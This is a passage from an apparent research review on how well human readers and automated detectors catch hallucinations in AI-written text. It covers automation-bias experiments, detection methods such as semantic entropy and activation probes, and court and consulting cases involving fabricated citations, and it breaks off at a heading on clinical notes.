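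The questions came from eight sets. Some were factual, while others asked whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose sets on which both people and models make mistakes. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's:

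- **No help.** People answered by themselves.
- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. They appeared in random order, and people did not see which one the model preferred.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Shi and colleagues also had each model answer every question alone. To see where the help mattered, they compared people's accuracy on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The last column of the table combines the gains they report with their overall figures.

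| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved, but people were right far less often on the questions where the model was wrong. The average hides this because the model was right on most questions, so a small gain there can offset a large loss elsewhere. Sonnet got 65.3% of the questions right, which makes 653 in every 1,000:

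| | Right, of the 653 Sonnet got right | Right, of the 347 Sonnet got wrong | Right, of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| Change | +48 | −56 | −8 |

The 48 extra right answers add little, because Sonnet alone already gave them, but the 56 lost ones were corrections that only the people could supply. If someone could always tell whether to trust the people or the model, combining Sonnet with unaided people would give the right answer to 78.0% of the questions, compared with about 72.4% for Sonnet and aided people.

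Sometimes Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate answer on the screen was right. In these cases, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about deceptive messages and 16% of the time on the questions about preferred replies. The order was random and the model's preference hidden, so people were not simply taking the top answer. The written reasons may have persuaded them.

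In one example, two replies to a question about whether music can harm hormones made the same four points, but one ended with a question about a film the user had watched. The user had preferred that reply, and all three people who judged without help also chose it. All three people who saw Sonnet's objection that the film question seemed out of place chose the other reply. The objection was reasonable given the text they were shown, but that text left out the earlier part of the conversation, which might have explained the mention of the film.

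Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. "Questions the model got wrong" are those it got wrong when working alone, and the advice people saw could differ from that answer. On the factual questions, for example, the models could search the web when working alone but not when advising. Accuracy on one factual set fell by 26.3 percentage points when people saw Sonnet's candidates. Some people therefore probably followed bad advice on questions that Sonnet had got right by itself, and those failures appear in the table under questions the model got right, where help looks most useful.

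Participants also answered separate questions, one at a time. A person reading an AI-written report sees only the model's version from the start and doesn't write their own answer first. The experiment is still the largest direct evidence that people's errors come to resemble a model's after they have seen its reasoning.

### Fluent text feels truer

People tend to believe statements that are easy to process. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and varied only how easily the words could be read against the background. People were more likely to judge the legible statements true. Repetition has a similar effect, because a statement feels easier to take in the second time. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, counts this "truth effect" among the reasons people feel deceived by language models that have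 no intention of deceiving them.

Related experiments have tested how a chatbot's tone affects whether people believe it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation weakening the common belief that machines lack intuition and judgement. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers.

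These studies show that the tone of an AI-written answer affects how much readers believe it. Tone is different from ease of reading, since a warm answer can be clumsily written, and the evidence on ease of reading comes from laboratory studies of short statements. Nearly everything a current model writes is easy to read, whether it's true or false. If ease of reading raises belief, it should raise belief in both true and false answers. Readers also lose a useful cue, because clumsy prose used to suggest that a writer didn't know the subject.

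### People defer to automated advice

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much. Researchers first studied it in aviation. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those with no aid, because they missed events the aid didn't report and followed its advice when their instruments contradicted it.

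This mechanism has the strongest evidence from language models. That evidence includes the results of Shi and colleagues and five experiments with 3,132 people by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, reported in PCWPlus.hu's *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026). The researchers asked six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and gave some people AI advice that was consistently wrong. Those people were right a third as often as the others and more than twice as confident.

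Few people remember the colour of a shirt in a film from 2002, so most participants had little knowledge to check the AI's advice against. Following it was reasonable if they expected the AI to be right more often than they were. Their rise in confidence is harder to defend, because the answer they adopted was still a guess.

Deferring to a model can improve accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' study, someone who always copied Sonnet's answer would have been right on 65.3% of the questions, more often than the people who answered with its help. But someone reviewing a report needs to find the model's errors, and a reviewer who always agrees with the model will find none.

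### Rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening, in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to say nothing is there.

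Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could take back a hasty answer. Later work by Wolfe's group showed that some rare targets remain hard to find even then. Readers can always go back and reread a passage, but they will do so only if something prompts a second look.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the effect to AI. As models make fewer errors, inspectors should miss a larger share of those that remain. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI improves. Suppose a claim takes three minutes to check. A reader will find an error every half hour, on average, if one claim in ten is false, but only every five hours if one in 100 is. By then, most people would have concluded that the document was sound.

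This mechanism applies more to errors from later models than to errors on later pages. It also challenges the assumption, in the example of the old and new models, that readers catch the same share of each kind of error whichever model made it. If the catch rate fell by about a quarter, as it did in the baggage task (from 93% to 70%), readers would catch about 7 of the new model's 20 errors instead of 9. They would miss 13, which is still fewer than the 18 they missed with the old model.

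The comparison is only a rough guide because it applies a result from visual search, where the target is in plain view, to reading, where a false date looks like any other date. Neither *Integrating AI into clinical education* nor the study of medical students varied how common errors were. Half the answers in both studies were wrong, so readers may catch a smaller share of errors in a document where one claim in 50 is false.

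### Attention falls over a long task

During the Second World War, radar operators sometimes missed signals towards the end of a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by asking people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it is the usual basis for the claim that readers check the last pages of a report less well than the first.

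Unlike someone watching a dial, a reader sets the pace, can take a break, and finds some pages more interesting than others. Anyone looking at the dial can also see the pointer jump, but even the most attentive reader will miss a subtle error without opening the source. Fatigue probably does most harm by making readers less willing to look things up.

Even a reader who never tires might check the last pages less because they run out of time. If a 30-page report has 20 claims per page and each claim takes three minutes to check, checking all 600 would take 30 hours. A reader who has three hours and starts at the beginning would get through only the first three pages.

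### Nobody seems to have measured catch rates by page

No published experiment appears to have measured how the share of errors that readers catch changes over the course of a long AI-written document. The claim that readers check late pages less well is a sensible inference from vigilance research and from readers' limited time, but the size of the effect is unknown, and it may not hold for most readers.

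Existing data might provide part of the answer. Shi and colleagues' participants answered questions in sessions of about an hour, and the platform recorded the time spent on each question. Comparing the first questions in a session with the last would show whether people deferred more as they went on. The researchers did not estimate these order effects, and short, separate questions would still be a poor substitute for a report.

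A proper test would plant the same errors at different places in otherwise accurate reports. One group of readers would see a false sales figure on page 3 and another group would see it on page 27, so the difficulty of the error could not explain the result. Some readers would start in the middle, to separate the effect of the error's position from that of fatigue. The researchers would also need to record which sources readers opened, to tell whether those who missed an error had checked badly or not checked at all.

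Readers could check the later parts of a document either more or less carefully than the earlier parts. Those who turn straight to the conclusions may check them hardest, and someone who finds a mistake on page 4 may trust the rest less and check it harder. But twenty pages without a visible mistake could make a reader complacent. Shi and colleagues' review of older automation research describes this kind of complacency, in which people with a heavy workload monitor a system less well just when they trust it most.

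This gap matters because the model's error rate may not rise much from page to page. In biographies written by GPT-4o, accuracy fell mostly within the first 200 words. If a report's later pages are no less accurate than its middle ones, any extra danger in them must come from how people read them.

### What helps people notice errors

Knowing the subject helps readers catch plausible errors. *Integrating AI into clinical education* cites a study of skin lesions in which most general practitioners failed to reject incorrect AI diagnoses, but those who knew some dermatology did better. A summary from the University of Warwick describes an assessment in which second-year economics and management students evaluated AI-generated answers. Only 20% identified the hallucinations, and academically stronger students were more likely to do so.

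Expertise does not guarantee that readers will catch errors, however. The trainee doctors had years of medical education and still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports from tests in healthcare that experts often struggle to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them. Its overall finding is that AI makes people's performance slightly better in some cases and much worse in others.

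Incentives have worked less well. The students' grades depended on finding the hallucinations, yet four-fifths of the students failed to find them. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct judgements, but the trained models still misled them. Rewards make people try harder, but rereading a plausible sentence does not reveal that it is false.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a warning that the answers might be inaccurate improved detection of hallucinations without significantly reducing belief in the genuine answers. This is better than one might expect, because a warning could make people doubt everything, so that they catch more errors but also reject more true statements. The trainees who used AI most often, for instance, tended to judge more strictly, which doesn't necessarily mean they judged more accurately. The warning in *Fakes of Varying Shades* was fresh, and the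 answers were short. The small permanent notice under a chatbot's text box may have less effect, because users stop noticing it.

Verification tools help the people who use them. Liao and Sundar found that these tools can make users more sceptical. Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they had access to fact-checking tools, because the decision to check depended mainly on the person, with some users always checking and others never doing so. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though they may already have been more careful.

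The best results have come from tools that let reviewers quickly check the original source. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing debt cases in which a creditor asks the court for a ruling by default. The assistant answered each question about a case with citations to the documents, so the reviewer could look at the relevant passage. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they worked 24% to 34% faster.

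This conflicts less with Shi and colleagues' results than it first appears to. Their subtask assistant also raised overall accuracy, by two points, while the catch rate on the model's errors fell by 14. An assistant can improve overall accuracy even as reviewers catch fewer of its mistakes, so both figures are worth knowing before relying on such a tool. Still, there is good reason to expect citations to do better than written arguments, because a reviewer can open the account statement and check whether a balance is there instead of taking the assistant's word for it.

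*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* draws a similar lesson from earlier fact-checking work by Jain and colleagues, in which just showing people a model's output was often ineffective and the form of the help mattered. People relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence but not its verdict. They had to reach their own conclusion and could base it on something other than the model's prose.

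## What automatic checks catch and what they miss

Software catches many hallucinations, but it also flags many correct statements and often fails to identify which words are wrong. The three main detection methods are comparing several answers to the same question, reading the model's internal activity, and checking each claim against outside evidence. Premise 4, that software does not make up for what readers miss, holds best for errors that a model repeats every time someone asks the same question. It holds less well for subtle errors in general, which are not always the hardest for software to find.

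Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct statement. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Comparing several answers to the same question

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applies the idea behind Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, that guesses tend to vary between attempts, to longer texts. It has the model respond to the same prompt several more times, then measures how well the new responses agree with each sentence of the original. It needs no database or access to the model's internals, so it can be used with commercial chatbots. The first test covered 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, and the most accurate version needed a lot of computing.

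Wording complicates the comparison, because a model can state one fact in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping the answers by meaning:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
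3. The program calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, the calculation is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone asks a model when a company opened its first factory, and the model gives these five answers:

- "It opened in 1912."
- "The first factory dates from 1912."
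- "1912."
- "It opened in 1921."
- "The company opened it in 1908."

The first three answers mean the same thing, so the groups contain 60%, 20% and 20% of the answers. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they all differed. A program that treated each wording as a separate answer would get 1.61 both for these answers and for five sentences that all gave 1912 in different words.

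Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Some mistakes came from how the program grouped answers. In one case, it separated an answer that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from others that gave 1 October 1998, and flagged a correct answer.

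Long texts need extra steps, because a model that rewrites a paragraph may choose different facts to include. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared three new answers to each question with the original claim. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But a report with 600 claims would need 1,800 new answers, even with one question per claim. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) adds that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers can require 45 comparisons.

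### Answer length does almost as well

Some detectors may be measuring little more than the length of an answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several of them on short factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. Using only the average length of several sampled answers to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Scores from Eigenscore, which analyses the model's hidden states across several answers, had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

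The paper also found that earlier tests had made some detectors look better than they were. Those tests marked an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed, whether or not they were true, so a detector that responded to length appeared to be finding errors. When a language model marked the answers by meaning instead, the AUROC of one detector fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the drop is 31% when measured from the original score.

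Length is even less useful for checking a long report. It may help identify which of many short answers are wrong, but it can't identify which of the 600 claims in a single document to check.

### Errors that recur in every sample

Comparing answers can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If all five answers in the factory example had been 1921, the entropy would have been 0, the same as for five correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and exclude those that a model has learned from false training data.

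Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common and how detectable these repeated errors are in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On science questions, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total.

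The table gives the average AUROC for four models and two sets of questions, calculated from the published results. The researchers trained the activation classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
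| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors. This is expected, because the model gives these wrong answers every time, while some of its correct answers vary.

The last row shows the remedy Tan and colleagues propose. They give the answer to a second model, train a classifier on that model's activations, and combine its score with the original classifier's. The idea is that different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

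Much of the gain may come from using a more capable second model. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B, a classifier using Qwen's own activations scored 0.83. One using Llama 3.1 70B's activations scored 0.87, and combining the two raised this only to 0.88. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters also helped, but raised the score to 0.85 at most. A developer checking the most capable model available would have no stronger one to use. Different models can also make the same errors, as they did on the hardest questions in the medical genetics test.

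### Reading the model's internal activity

A classifier that reads activations can check for errors while the model is still writing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains one to predict semantic entropy without sampling several answers. But such a classifier probably misses the same errors, since an error the model repeats consistently across samples has low semantic entropy.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained classifiers to find false details directly:

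1. A model writes thousands of long answers full of names, dates and citations.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searches the web and labels each of these details as supported or not.
3. The researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the hidden state at each token.
4. When the model writes something new, the probe scores each token as it appears. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens.

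For the most accurate version, the researchers also trained small adjustments to the model itself. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, including the share of invented details each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. For trivia questions, only the answer counted.

| Test | Probe, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Probe, share caught | Semantic entropy, share caught |
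|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.90 | 0.71 | 72% | 39% |
| Long medical texts | 0.91 | 0.60 | 71% | 26% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.98 | 0.81 | 95% | 55% |

Both methods did worse on long texts. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts.

A 72% catch rate is more useful when errors are common. Suppose a report contains 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 50 are invented. The probe would flag 36 of the invented details and 95 correct ones. A reader who checked only those 131 details, about an eighth of the total, would find nearly three-quarters of the errors. If a better model invented only five details, the probe would flag about four of them along with about 100 correct ones. A reader who keeps finding that flagged details are correct may stop checking them.

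Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. They tried stopping the model and having it say "I don't know" whenever a probe's score for a token passed a threshold. This reduced hallucinations meaningfully only when it also removed about half of the correct answers.

The training labels also contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling program found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. The probes are designed to find invented details, so they may miss a false relationship between real ones. For example, a report might name a real judge and a real case but attribute the majority opinion to the judge who dissented.

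Users of commercial chatbots can't read the model's activations, but they could run the finished text through an open model and probe that model's activations. Probes trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they checked another model's text. They did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones, perhaps because the open model lacks some of the information needed to judge a larger model's claims. All five models in this test were open, so the results for current commercial models could be worse.

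### Whether late errors are harder to detect

Two studies compare how well earlier and later errors are detected within a single output. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as they reasoned through problems. Claude 4.5 labelled whether each sentence introduced an error. The table shows how well the probes found those errors in Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning.

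| | First third of the reasoning | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | about 0.89 | about 0.82 |
| Errors flagged | 31–34% | over 80% |
| Flags that were right | about 75% | about 75% |
| Sentences classified correctly | about 89% | about 74% |

The probes caught a much larger share of late errors than early ones, which counts against the idea that software misses late errors more often. But they did so by flagging many more sentences. The figures imply they wrongly flagged about 2% of the sound sentences in the first third and about a third of those in the last. The fall in AUROC shows that new errors became harder to distinguish from sound reasoning.

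Lu and colleagues trained a second probe to judge whether the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong. It correctly judged 78% of Llama's final answers, but about 73% of those answers were wrong, so a program that rejected every answer would have been right almost as often. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, which got about half its answers wrong, the probe was right 88% of the time.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long factual texts written by four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. False claims often came in runs. Those that directly followed another false claim outnumbered those that started a run by nearly four to one overall, though only by about two to one in the largest model. Their semantic entropy was also 28% to 34% lower, so a detector that catches the start of a run may miss much of what follows.

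Lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean a lower catch rate, because a detector could still tell false claims from correct ones if the correct claims at the same points in the text also have lower entropy. It would most clearly reduce the catch rate of a program that uses one fixed threshold throughout a document, since fewer of the later errors would exceed it. A person checking the document could compensate by reading the whole passage around a flagged claim.

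### Checking each claim against evidence

A program that looks up each claim doesn't depend on the model's own uncertainty, so it can catch self-consistent errors. Much like HalluHard's judge, *FactAlign* (2024) splits the text into claims, searches for evidence and checks whether the evidence supports each one.

The cost is modest compared with human checking. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE, a checker that makes five searches per claim, took 28 minutes and $0.49 per response and agreed with human checkers on 84% of claims. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three people each checked 1,952 claims, using up to ten web pages per claim, which took 294 hours in total, or about three minutes per judgement. SAFE is too slow to check a text as the model writes it, but fast enough for a report that someone will read the next day.

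A bigger problem is that the evidence often neither supports nor contradicts a claim. In *VERISCORE* (2024), human checkers judged claims using only the search results that a program had retrieved. They found 55% of the claims supported and 2.8% contradicted, which leaves about 42% inconclusive. A program that treats every inconclusive claim as false will flag many true statements, while one that accepts them will miss invented details that no web page contradicts.

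More searching doesn't necessarily help. In the same study, the first search result was informative for 35.6% of claims, compared with 13.3% for the last. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the short extracts search engines return often lack context and can mislead the program, and that too many results can distract it. Their checker searched less than SAFE but agreed with people more often. Wikipedia provides fuller context but covers fewer subjects, and neither Wikipedia nor web search helps with a private contract or an unpublished interview.

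A program that looks up each claim separately is unaffected by where the claim appears in a document. But if a model states the best-known facts first, its later details will tend to be more obscure, and the program will find less evidence about them. These studies did not test whether this makes evidence checks less accurate towards the end of a text.

### Subtle errors are not always the hardest

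*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tests premise 4 most directly. The researchers altered details in Chinese and English texts based on Wikipedia and existing question sets, then asked 14 language models whether each text contained a hallucination. One obvious alteration turned an Israeli music duo into a Norwegian one. A moderate one changed which season of a reality show an actress had appeared in. A subtle one reduced a song's run in the charts from 29 weeks to 28.

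On average, the models caught 87.5% of the texts with obvious errors, 76.7% of those with moderate errors and 81.6% of those with subtle errors. They caught texts with subtle errors more often than texts with moderate ones, so subtlety alone did not determine how hard an error was to catch.

How the researchers made the subtle errors may explain part of this. They added invented details to some of the subtle texts, such as a magazine article praising the song's "unique modulation", which may have been easier to notice than a small change to a number. Many texts also contained several altered details, and a model got credit for flagging the text for any one of them. A reply of "uncertain" counted as half a catch.

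The catch rates don't count false alarms, which were common. Half the texts were correct, and the models had an average catch rate of about 82% but an average accuracy of only about 65%, which implies that they wrongly flagged about half of the correct texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 84% in Chinese and 85% in English, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. The test did not include the leading models of late 2026.

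The models were much worse at locating the errors. Qiu and colleagues scored them on both the share of errors they found and the share of flagged passages that were actually wrong, and the combined score averaged 39.5% for moderate errors. A warning that a report contains an error somewhere is little help if the reader must then check all 600 claims to find it. In tests of five Qwen3 models, web search improved both detection and location, generally by more than reasoning before answering did. It helped the weaker models most, but some of them still did worse with search than the best models did without it.

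The researchers also altered one step in records of agents' tasks, and here subtler errors were harder to locate. When the models correctly judged that a record contained a hallucination, they identified the first wrong step in 56.0% of obvious cases, 47.2% of moderate ones and 45.4% of subtle ones.

Planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves, so Qiu and colleagues compared the 14 models' accuracy on planted errors with their accuracy on naturally occurring hallucinations. The two were strongly correlated for texts (0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English) but only weakly for English agent records (0.17). Accuracy on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would judge a real agent's work.

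## What has gone wrong in law, consulting, medicine and research

Courts have fined lawyers and dismissed claims over AI errors, and a consulting firm has repaid part of its fee. Most well-known failures involve cited works that don't exist, which anyone can prove by searching. Studies that check every answer, whether or not it looks suspicious, also find many real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how common subtle errors are.

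### Court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation in their work. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. More than half of the errors were reference failures, in which the cited work does not exist, and the airline's challenge helped expose them.

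Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track false citations that no court discussed. The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

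The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Many of these record a warning or an order to explain, and only 116 of the 587 are marked as leading to a professional sanction.

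Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresentations of real sources. The last two are content failures, in which the source exists but doesn't say what the filing claims. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, also lists citations of cases that later rulings have overturned. An overturned case is no longer the law, but citing it is neither a fabrication nor a content failure, because the case exists and may say exactly what the lawyer claims.

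Fabricated citations were the most common type of case law hallucination up to mid-December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). The mix may be changing. In a February 2026 opinion, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

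The known cases are a tiny share of all litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American cases in the database with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, warns that the rate includes only errors that someone caught. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain errors.

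Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He credits the fall mainly to better models and tools, and told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise, because he doesn't find every decision as soon as it is issued. They also lag behind the technology, since a court may take months to rule on a filing.

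### A correction that kept the errors

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, shows how content errors can remain after a correction. On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief that he had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law.

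The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had not verified the citations, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. The judge, Lori Will, found in an order of 1 July (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, 2026) that the lawyer had removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people with a duty of loyalty to a company almost always have financial interests aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real case about using company money for personal benefit, but it does not contain that principle.

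The lawyer then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. He insisted that the cited cases were real and supported his arguments. Will rejected the complaint because the parties had nothing to negotiate over false citations.

Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to find. A reader can check a quotation by searching the opinion for its exact words, but has to read the opinion to check a paraphrase. A search for the name *Perconti* would have found a real case and no sign of a problem. The defendants' lawyers found the errors by comparing first the brief, and then the corrected version, with the cases cited.

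The lawyer had more experience with AI than most. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the cases himself. The firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics.

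A federal court in Oregon dealt with a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. Deleting an invented citation leaves the claim that depended on it without support.

### What the solicitors' regulator expects

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA, 2026), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its supervision guidance on 12 June. The update followed a court ruling on the litigation work that people who are not authorised lawyers may do under supervision. The guidance covers all legal work, and its rules on how much to check also suit drafts written with AI.

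The SRA's *Effective supervision* bases the amount of checking on the risk. A supervisor might need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, but could check a small sample of standardised, low-risk work. The sample should include work that the junior person has not asked the supervisor to review. This matters for subtle errors because someone who has missed an error has no reason to flag it.

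The guidance also expects supervisors to check more of a trainee's work than of an experienced colleague's. But a colleague's good track record is less reassuring once they start using AI, because they earned it by working differently. The Delaware brief came from a senior lawyer who had led his firm's training on the subject.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published on 17 August, applies these duties directly to AI. Solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Finding the case in a database meets only part of this standard, because someone has to read the case to know whether it advances the argument.

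The Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The reports concern supervision and client confidentiality as well as inaccurate citations, so the total is not a count of hallucinations. Some came from judges, and others from solicitors who reported themselves.

### Consulting reports

In 2025 Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the computer system that applies penalties to jobseekers. The report cited academic works that do not exist (reference failures) and attributed an invented quotation to a real federal court judgment (a content failure).

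Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors by reading the report. It credited a law professor at the same university with a book on a subject outside her field. Rudge knew her work and had never heard of the book, so the error was obvious to him. A civil servant reading the footnote would have seen a plausible title by a real expert.

Deloitte issued a revised version in October 2025 with the same recommendations. It disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o and said it had resolved the matter with the client. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its A$440,000 contract, reported as A$97,587, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude. That is about 22% of the contract price.

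Rudge noticed that the revised report sometimes replaced a single invented reference with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. If he was right, the revision fixed the references without settling whether the claims were sound. Even if every work in the new list existed, readers could not assume that the report's conclusions were based on those works.

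Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reported in June that a KPMG report on AI also contained many hallucinations. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, warned at the same time that hallucinated citations were becoming more common. That warning concerns invented references, which software can find by looking up each entry in a bibliography. It is weaker evidence about whether the KPMG report described its real sources correctly.

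### Clinical notes

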